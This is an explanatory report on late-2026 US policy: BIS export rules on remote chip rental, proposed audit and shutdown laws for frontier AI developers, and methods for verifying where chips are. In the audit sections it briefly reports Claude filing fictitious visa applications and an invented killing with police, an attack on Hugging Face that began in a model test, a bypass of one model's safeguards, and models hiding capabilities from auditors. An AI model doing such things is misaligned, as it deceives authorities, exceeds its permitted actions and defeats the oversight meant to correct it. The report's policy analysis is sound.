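Many operators don't have the necessary information. Some rent out only the building, power and cooling to tenants who bring the chips. Such an operator may know little about who ultimately uses the machines, an analyst told The Straits Times (*Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). The analyst added that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators.

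### Licenses for five countries

BIS also began requiring a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It said these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies to any quantity of chips, whoever will use them. When it reviews applications, BIS will consider how well each country's own export controls work and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

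Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore receive chips for its own data center in Johor without one, but a Malaysian company there would need a license. Section 744.24 has no exemption for American companies, so Microsoft would need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP in Johor to a Chinese developer.

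The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five. BIS also warned that it would consider import restrictions and tougher chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. If a Chinese company moves its rentals from Malaysia to another country, the Secretary could extend the licensing requirement there too.

### A Malaysian data center

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center with 3,000 H100s, which it bought before November 2026. It has three customers:

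- An American software company rents 1,500 chips.
- A Chinese AI developer rents 600.
- A company in Singapore rents 900. It uses 200 of them to train a model for a client in Shenzhen and the other 700 for local clients.

The Chinese developer's 600 chips have a combined TPP of about 9.5 million, which is below the threshold. The 200 chips used for the client in Shenzhen add 3.2 million, for a total of 12.7 million. If BIS counts all Chinese use together, the data center needs a license. If BIS counts each customer separately, the data center may not need one unless BIS attributes all 900 of the Singapore company's chips to its Chinese client.

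The table assumes that BIS counts all Chinese use together and includes only the chips actually working for a Chinese company.

| Situation | Chinese use (TPP) | License under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Current customers | 12.7 million | Needed |
| The Singapore company drops its Shenzhen client | 9.5 million | Not needed |
| The American company leaves and the Chinese developer takes its chips | 36.4 million | Needed before the change |
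| The Chinese customer is a retailer that only ranks products | 3.2 million | Not needed, if BIS receives the report |

An honest owner can still get the first row wrong, because it may not know that the Singapore company has a client in Shenzhen.

The owner now wants 500 more H100s. Because the owner is a Malaysian company, its supplier needs a license for the shipment even if all the new chips will serve the American customer. The supplier also asks about the existing customers. If the Singapore company's contract forbids the owner to discuss the Singapore company's business, the supplier must assume the least favorable answer until someone resolves the question.

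A data center that was already over the threshold on November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days to keep serving its Chinese customers. AnJie Broad stresses that the owner must have the license by February 17, 2027, not merely have applied for it. BIS repeated the deadline in guidance on December 1, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

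### BIS reinterprets its 2023 rule

BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal all along. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere if the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies thought this applied only when the Chinese company received the chips. BIS now says the requirement also covered chips for a data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

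This test measures a customer's share of a data center, while section 744.24 measures an amount of computing power. In the example, the Chinese developer has 20% of the chips. If it took over the American customer's chips, it would have 70%, and the older requirement might apply as well. A Chinese company renting 60 of a small data center's 100 H100s would be far below 12 million TPP but could still fail the older test.

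BIS's reading is plausible when a provider builds a data center for one Chinese customer. If ByteDance chooses the chips and reserves all of them in advance, it is natural to say that the provider bought them for ByteDance. NVIDIA may have worried about majority use before BIS published this reading, since it had told its Malaysian cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services.

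But BIS's own record counts against the view that majority rental has needed a license since 2023, whatever its purpose. BIS said in 2023 that it was still considering what to do about rental. In May 2025 it treated training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military or weapons uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) described. If the broader license requirement had already existed, BIS would probably have mentioned it in guidance on this subject.

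Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". The claims put pressure on operators even if a court would reject them, because a company that reports itself admits to a possible violation, while one that stays silent may still need BIS to approve its next shipment.

### The repeal and the rules for chip factories

The November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the program for approving data centers in advance. It also removed the controls on model weights, so the government has no published rule aimed specifically at them. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

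Another part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that design their own chips and order them from foreign factories. Since January 2025, a separate BIS rule has required factories to presume that many advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now left them fewer ways to do so. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some designers in friendly countries, including Israel, because they can't qualify as "authorized" and may not yet have BIS's individual approval.

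### Rental inside the United States

The new rule doesn't require anyone to get a license when a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia. Section 744.24 covers exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and the National Law Review points out that installing chips in an American data center involves none of these. The older restrictions on knowingly helping with weapons or military intelligence still apply.

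The new rule is therefore strictest where the US government has the least direct access to the data center. BIS probably left out domestic rental because export law gives it authority only over chips that go abroad. The unfinished 2024 cloud proposal, which relied on a different law, would have covered American data centers.

Chinese developers may be reluctant to rent compute in Virginia, where American intelligence agencies could watch them more easily. But a developer that needs chips badly enough could accept that risk and find a provider willing to rent to it.

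### Does BIS have the authority?

WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be expanding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology, but Section 744.24 also restricts a service that one foreign company sells to another. In 2009, BIS advised that the EAR did not cover such services.

BIS can answer that it is still controlling chips. Export law has long let it refuse a shipment because of what the buyer plans to do with it, and renting the chips to a Chinese developer counts as a use. On this view, the 2009 opinion remains correct about services, but the hardware used to provide them can still need a license. Legal 500 similarly describes the rule as narrowing the earlier position without fully overturning it.

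That argument is fairly strong for new shipments but weaker for chips that a Malaysian company lawfully bought years ago with no condition about rental. For those, BIS must show that accepting a new customer over a network changes the chips' "end use", even though the chips still do the same calculations in the same building. If a new customer does count as a change in end use, BIS can control much of the service by controlling the hardware, and its 2009 distinction has little practical effect.

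WilmerHale observes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing an existing service past the deadline without a license. BIS says only that the operator would "face future export restrictions". That threat may be enough to make operators comply, because an operator that proved it needed no license for its old chips could still be unable to buy new ones.

BIS had supported a bill to give it clearer authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, license and punish under the 2018 act. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, but the Senate has not passed it.

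The bill would let Commerce require a license if remote use of controlled equipment could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Because the bill covers access itself, it could also give BIS a clearer basis for controlling compute rental in the United States.

### The defense bill

Congress may settle part of the dispute through its annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to include three measures on chips. House and Senate leaders had already approved them.

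The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also includes provisions against Chinese AI companies remotely accessing advanced chips in foreign data centers. The Match Act would restrict more chipmaking tools. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

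NVIDIA and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on November 30, NVIDIA said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can record chips' locations for government audits. Location records could help catch smuggling, but they would not show who was renting a chip that had never moved.

None of this was law on December 4, and the text of the defense bill was not yet final. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in it. Their effect on BIS's authority will depend on the wording. If the law clearly gave BIS power over remote access, section 744.24 would be much harder to challenge, though this would not prove that BIS was right about its 2023 rule.

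### Malaysia's response

Malaysia, which has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, said it would comply. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers on November 18 to follow the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also asked Washington to clarify how the rules apply to services for third parties. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he said operators serving customers from outside the United States could face more extensive checks.

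His ministry didn't yet know how many of those customers were Chinese. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and how many chips they import, but a broader data center bill may not reach parliament until 2027. American officials are asking operators for customer information that the Malaysian government has never collected.

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the danger, saying that Western companies dominate the country's large cloud facilities and mostly use them for their own needs. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions could at worst take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That estimate assumes that data center operations are disrupted for six months and that companies postpone a quarter of the capacity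 under construction.

A property consultant told The Straits Times (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026) that investors in Johor had become "more selective" but had not pulled out their money. Lenders also have reason to be careful, since a data center without a license may lose its customers and its chip supply. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises them to consider how licensing could affect revenue and the value of their collateral.

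### Expected effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign access. The same person estimated that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

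Moonshot has also looked harder for computing power in Europe. The five-country license doesn't apply there, but section 744.24 does. A European provider could serve Moonshot legally by staying under the threshold or by getting a license. A provider that already has all the chips it needs may also face fewer questions from suppliers than one that is still expanding.

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new rule could explain only part of the delay. A source told Reuters that American companies' defenses against distillation had already slowed the work, and that the restrictions on computing could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defenses mainly hinder the refinement of existing models, while losing rented chips would do more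 harm to the large training runs needed for new ones.

These forecasts come mostly from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cutoff that BIS has not announced. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that chips used remotely abroad provide about 37% of China's computing power, all of which the country would lose if every such rental ended. The actual loss should be smaller, because BIS may grant licenses and the rule exempts recommendations, small rentals and data centers in the United States.

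The effect will also differ among companies. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consulting firm, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centers than do developers that train on a mixture of NVIDIA and Chinese chips. Companies that only build applications may barely be affected. The founder of one education company told The Straits Times (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, 2026) that few such firms train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the best chips.

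Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors they expect Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Triolo said China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

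## September to December 2026: outside audits of AI developers

The November 2026 rental rule let American officials ask who uses chips in Malaysia, but they had no similar way to check what an American company does with its own chips in Texas. California already makes the largest developers publish safety plans. New York and Illinois will do the same, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit.

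In autumn 2026, six technology companies promised outside audits in an accord with President Trump, and members of Congress proposed making them mandatory. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that the large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What an auditor checks

A safety plan describes what a company intends to do, and an auditor tries to find out whether the company did it. If a developer promises on its website to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, an auditor would ask for the test records, check that the company tested the same version it released, and interview the people who approved the release.

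A full audit could cover several subjects, each of which requires its own kind of access:

- For security, such as who can copy a model's weights, the auditor needs access logs and permission to attempt a break-in.
- For safety procedures, it needs internal documents and private conversations with staff.
- For test results, it needs to run the model itself, preferably with the safeguards off.
- For reported compute, it needs records of the chips, the hours they ran and the training run.

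Compute is the easiest of these to express as a number, but a count of chip-hours may not show whether a training run crossed a legal threshold. Suppose a developer reports a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold in the state laws, and its records show 75 million H100-hours at 16 bits. At 40% utilization, those hours would come to about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, and the laws would apply. But the developer's figure would be correct if its chips had achieved only 34%. The auditor could check the utilization logs, or calculate the total independently using the model's size and the amount of training data.

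The value of an audit also depends on the standard it applies. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill under which large developers would hire licensed auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. But they would check whether a company was following its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

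Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups went further in a September letter to Senate leaders, asking for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, it asks each company for four layers of checks:

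- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The arrangement resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, and it gives the external auditor a fairly narrow job. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

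The accord has no compute threshold. It describes what every company that trains and deploys frontier models should do, but only the six signatories committed to doing it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models, did not sign. NVIDIA signed, although most of its business is chips and the commitments concern models.

Companies can ignore the accord without breaking the law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text allows that Congress or regulators might later turn its steps into law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that the accord includes no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

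The first deadlines came on December 3, when the companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force of federal officials that Trump had announced in October. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
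| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. That may be sensible if the auditors help improve the standards, but auditors who help design a control will later be checking their own work.

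The SI Force may eventually ask for more. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify and enforce compliance. He cited existing product liability law as one way to hold developers responsible, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report would be due around February 1.

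Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted fictitious visa applications to the State Department and reported an invented killing to the Philadelphia police. The administration's SI Force responded that companies had to report such incidents immediately, but it did not name a penalty for reporting late, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A company might still comply to stay on good terms with the government, especially after the June order that took Anthropic's models offline.

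### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the oversight part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept reviews by "independent verification organizations", which are approved outside auditors. The June draft would have required developers to hire, and presumably pay, their own auditors.

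The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Commerce could therefore act before a model is released. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

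Commerce published no such finding for its June order against Anthropic, and the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have been hard to call an imminent catastrophe. The government might have had a better case about Mythos 5.

The July version would also have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers about audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, she also wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

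Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) notes that the revised act sets no binding federal safety standards. Auditors would therefore presumably still judge each company mainly against its own plan.

### Approval before release, and evaluators on site

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. He said in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service that the bill would provide oversight of "the most advanced" AI development. According to Transformer, the bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

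FRONTIER lets a model go on sale unless the Commerce Secretary finds a danger, whereas MONITOR requires the developer to satisfy officials first. Under MONITOR, a slow or understaffed agency would therefore hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones.

A separate bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would limit the delay. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review it, with the option of taking 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline protects developers from slow reviews, but the models that are hardest to evaluate would also be the most likely to be released before their review is finished.

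The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in early December. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Transformer reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

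An on-site evaluator can see problems that a company might tidy up before a twice-yearly visit. But evaluators who share an office with the developers for years may come to see things as the developers do.

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer. Developers would pay most of the cost of private audits, while taxpayers would pay for government evaluators unless Congress charged the companies, as New York will do for its new office.

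### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a more limited law in July. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut off a system after consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) describes these orders as temporary slowdowns or terminations for models that threaten catastrophic harm. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

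The act covers a system only if training it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilization. That is close to the FRONTIER threshold, but the FLOP that $100 million buys will rise as computing gets cheaper.

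The revenue test is a bigger problem. Read literally, it would exclude new models, whose behavior people know least about, because they earned nothing in the previous year. The act also covers only systems offered to other people, and its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

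Lieu wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ended. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, and says he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further.

The four proposals from members of Congress compare as follows:

| | Coverage | Who evaluates | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Training above 10^26 operations | Private verification organizations | After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, in the July text |
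| MONITOR | Advanced models | A regulator in Commerce | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE outline | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | When there is serious and immediate danger |
| Kill Switch | Over $100 million to train and $500 million in yearly revenue | Homeland Security reviews incident reports | After an incident, with other agencies consulted |

### Anthropic's draft

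Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER. He said the bill arguably made blocking a dangerous model harder than it is under existing law, and could have taken the place of stronger regulation later. He argued that Anthropic, a company known for warning about AI, had put its business interests first.

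Six weeks later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined something stricter. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposed:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access"
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

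Amodei's outline gives the government a clear power to stop a model, which the October draft did not, according to Hashim. But an outline leaves out many details that determine how strong a law is, such as the proof officials need and who picks the evaluators.

### Limiting how fast developers can move

According to Transformer, the SAFE outline would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which it could do by limiting compute and other inputs to development. Biden's 2023 order made American developers report large training runs but did not cap them. SAFE could therefore lead to the first federal limit on how much compute an American company may use in the United States.

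Suppose a regulator capped the growth of the largest training run at one doubling a year, instead of the doubling every six months that Sastry and colleagues reported. After two years, the largest run would be four times its original size instead of 16 times. But if better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, each operation would achieve eight times as much by then. The cap would therefore slow development considerably but not stop it, since progress would equal a 32-fold increase in compute with the cap and a 128-fold increase without it.

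Even that calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate with or without the cap. If AI systems do more of the research, the rate could rise. California officials have recommended letting the state cap the computing power that a company devotes to AI research done by AI systems, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Their recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and put major developers under continuous independent evaluation.

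A cap on automated research would be much harder to check than a cap on training. If a company could use only 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for automated research, an auditor would have to know what every large job was for. A model may put similar loads on the chips whether it is writing code for a customer or for its successor. The auditor would need to read project records and talk to staff, and the company could describe research as product development.

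SAFE may also take effect too late. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Wiblin, who supports California's plan, argues that AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of building their successors by summer 2027. If that happens, most of the federal law would take effect after the period that most worries its supporters.

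### Government or private evaluators?

Supporters of private auditors say these firms can adapt faster than government officials. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy organization Fathom, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too quickly for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could reward better methods, and private firms can usually pay specialists more than the government does.

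However, competition among auditors could also reward leniency. If a developer chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to renew its contract, an auditor that finds many faults may lose the work. Congress could instead have a regulator assign auditors, or collect the fees from developers and pay the auditors itself. FRONTIER's July version takes the weaker precaution of having the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, report annually on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

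The small number of developers strengthens the case for government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with about five frontier laboratories to evaluate, officials might work faster and more independently than a private auditing industry built from scratch. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. An evaluator without clearance may be unable to check a model's answers about weapons against classified information.

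Government evaluators need money and staff too. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring government assessments works only if the agency can keep up with every new model. The June draft would have given CAISI, Commerce's testing office, $300 million over about three years, or about $100 million a year. Each company it oversaw might spend $140 million on the computing for a single 10^26 run.

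Officials and auditors can also disagree about what independence means. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* explained that Trump's officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still have strong opinions about whether the developer should exist. Replacing private auditors with public ones would not remove the risk of bias, because officials have political interests of their own.

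### Secrecy, skills and cost

Auditors learn the most when they can see everything, but each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft, because a spy could recruit that person or a thief could steal their laptop. An auditor with several clients might also pass one developer's methods to another. Developers could reduce these risks by letting auditors run tests on the developer's own machines, but the auditors would then have to trust that they were testing the real model.

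Secrecy also limits how much the public benefits from the audits. The accord sends auditors' reports to a board committee and does not require the company to publish them, so a company could announce that it had passed an audit even if the report listed serious problems. A company would give away few technical secrets by publishing a short statement of what the auditors examined, what it refused to show them and which faults it had not fixed.

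The six signatories also have only four weeks between the December 3 meeting and their deadline to hire auditors, and all six will be looking in the same small field. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits of all frontier developers, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful and their reasoning harder to understand, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Few people can judge whether a test would catch a model that hides its capabilities, and many of them already work for the companies.

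Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training should be able to afford audits. Delays could cost them more than the audits themselves, particularly if a rival gets approval first. Industry groups also object to paying for several versions of the same inspection. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wants a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate covers state AI laws in general, not just audits, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

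A weak penalty could make refusing an audit cheaper than accepting one. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay about the June draft, calculated that a developer earning $30 billion a year would owe $365 million, or about 1% of its revenue, for refusing to comply on one count for a whole year. The essay suggested a daily fine of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever was greater, which would be $30 million a day for that developer.

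On December 4, the Associated Press reported that Congress still had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January, with about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need many Republican votes to override a veto. California's legislature returns on December 7, and its incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the state's recommendations.

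## How an inspector can check where chips are and who uses them

The November 2026 rental rule depends on how many chips a foreign data center provides to Chinese companies, and BIS has few ways to check that number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Ansari reviews 20 methods, including some that would require new chips.

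The main methods appear below in order of how much they could disclose about customers' work.

| Method | What it can show | What it discloses about customers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on site | Which chips are in a building | How much hardware is there | In use |
| Timing a chip's reply | That a chip is within a certain distance | Where it is and that it is running | Prototypes work |
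| Auditing a cloud provider | How much compute each customer received | The size and dates of its projects | Records exist, but no audit program |
| Classifying workloads | Whether a job is probably AI training | What kind of work it does, and when | Works if customers cooperate |
| Limits in hardware | How many operations a chip performed | Anything from a total to details of training | Years away |

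### Counting chips on site

Before a visit, the operator sends the inspector its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery records. The inspector then looks for a random sample of the listed chips. Suppose a data center should hold 3,000 H100s, but someone has sold 300 of them. A sample of 50 would include at least one missing chip more than 99% of the time. If only 30 were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of noticing.

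An inspector who counts the chips at a site needs an accurate list to compare the count with. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's export filings show total past shipments but not what a site holds today. BIS also doesn't generally require buyers to keep inventory logs. If the count falls short, it doesn't show where the missing chips went, as NVIDIA's count at Megaspeed illustrated.

An inspector can also be looking at the wrong machines. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled racks with non-working replica servers and labeled them with the real servers' serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm who their guides are, check that the equipment runs and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. A stronger test is to verify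 a working chip's identity using the cryptographic key inside it.

An inspector who counts chips learns almost nothing about what customers are computing. Avellar and Grunewald still rate counting as invasive, because a stranger has to enter the building and handle the equipment. Counting also takes a lot of labor. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect the money to make up for the agency's lack of staff and modern technology. They would let accredited private auditors do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

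Live video is cheaper, although an operator might use AI to fake it. An inspector could also require the owner to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace chips when they fail, and one American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but nobody has used it to enforce export controls.

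All these checks start from sites and chips that the inspector knows about. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities, which is partly why they missed the country's secret weapons program.

### Timing a chip's reply

A chip's location can also be checked from a distance, by sending it a message, or "ping", and measuring how long the answer takes. The server that sends the message is at a known location, and the chip signs its answer with its own key. No signal travels faster than light, so:

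maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, or anywhere else in China. An answer that takes 50 milliseconds only limits the distance to 7,500 kilometers. The chip might be in Shanghai, or it might be in Johor on a slow connection, so a slow answer is a reason to investigate. A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is outside China, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Johor or Singapore, which are next to each other.

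The method is cheap compared with the profits of the major chipmakers. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the chip software at under $1 million and the network of servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same earlier study, gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. CSET found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections and concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a few visits.

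Researchers have made a basic version of location verification work on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). BIS had named the method as one way national validated end users might show that their chips hadn't moved (rebuilding.tech, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*), but it dropped that program before anyone could learn much from it.

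A chip can't respond to pings while it is in a crate or switched off, so they won't catch a smuggler during shipping. Someone has to keep a list of chips that should be responding and follow up when one stops. Interference with the network or the servers can also make the results misleading, and a person with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

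### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the world's stock by Epoch AI's count. The number should grow under the requirement NVIDIA announced on November 30. The company also says it will visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be.

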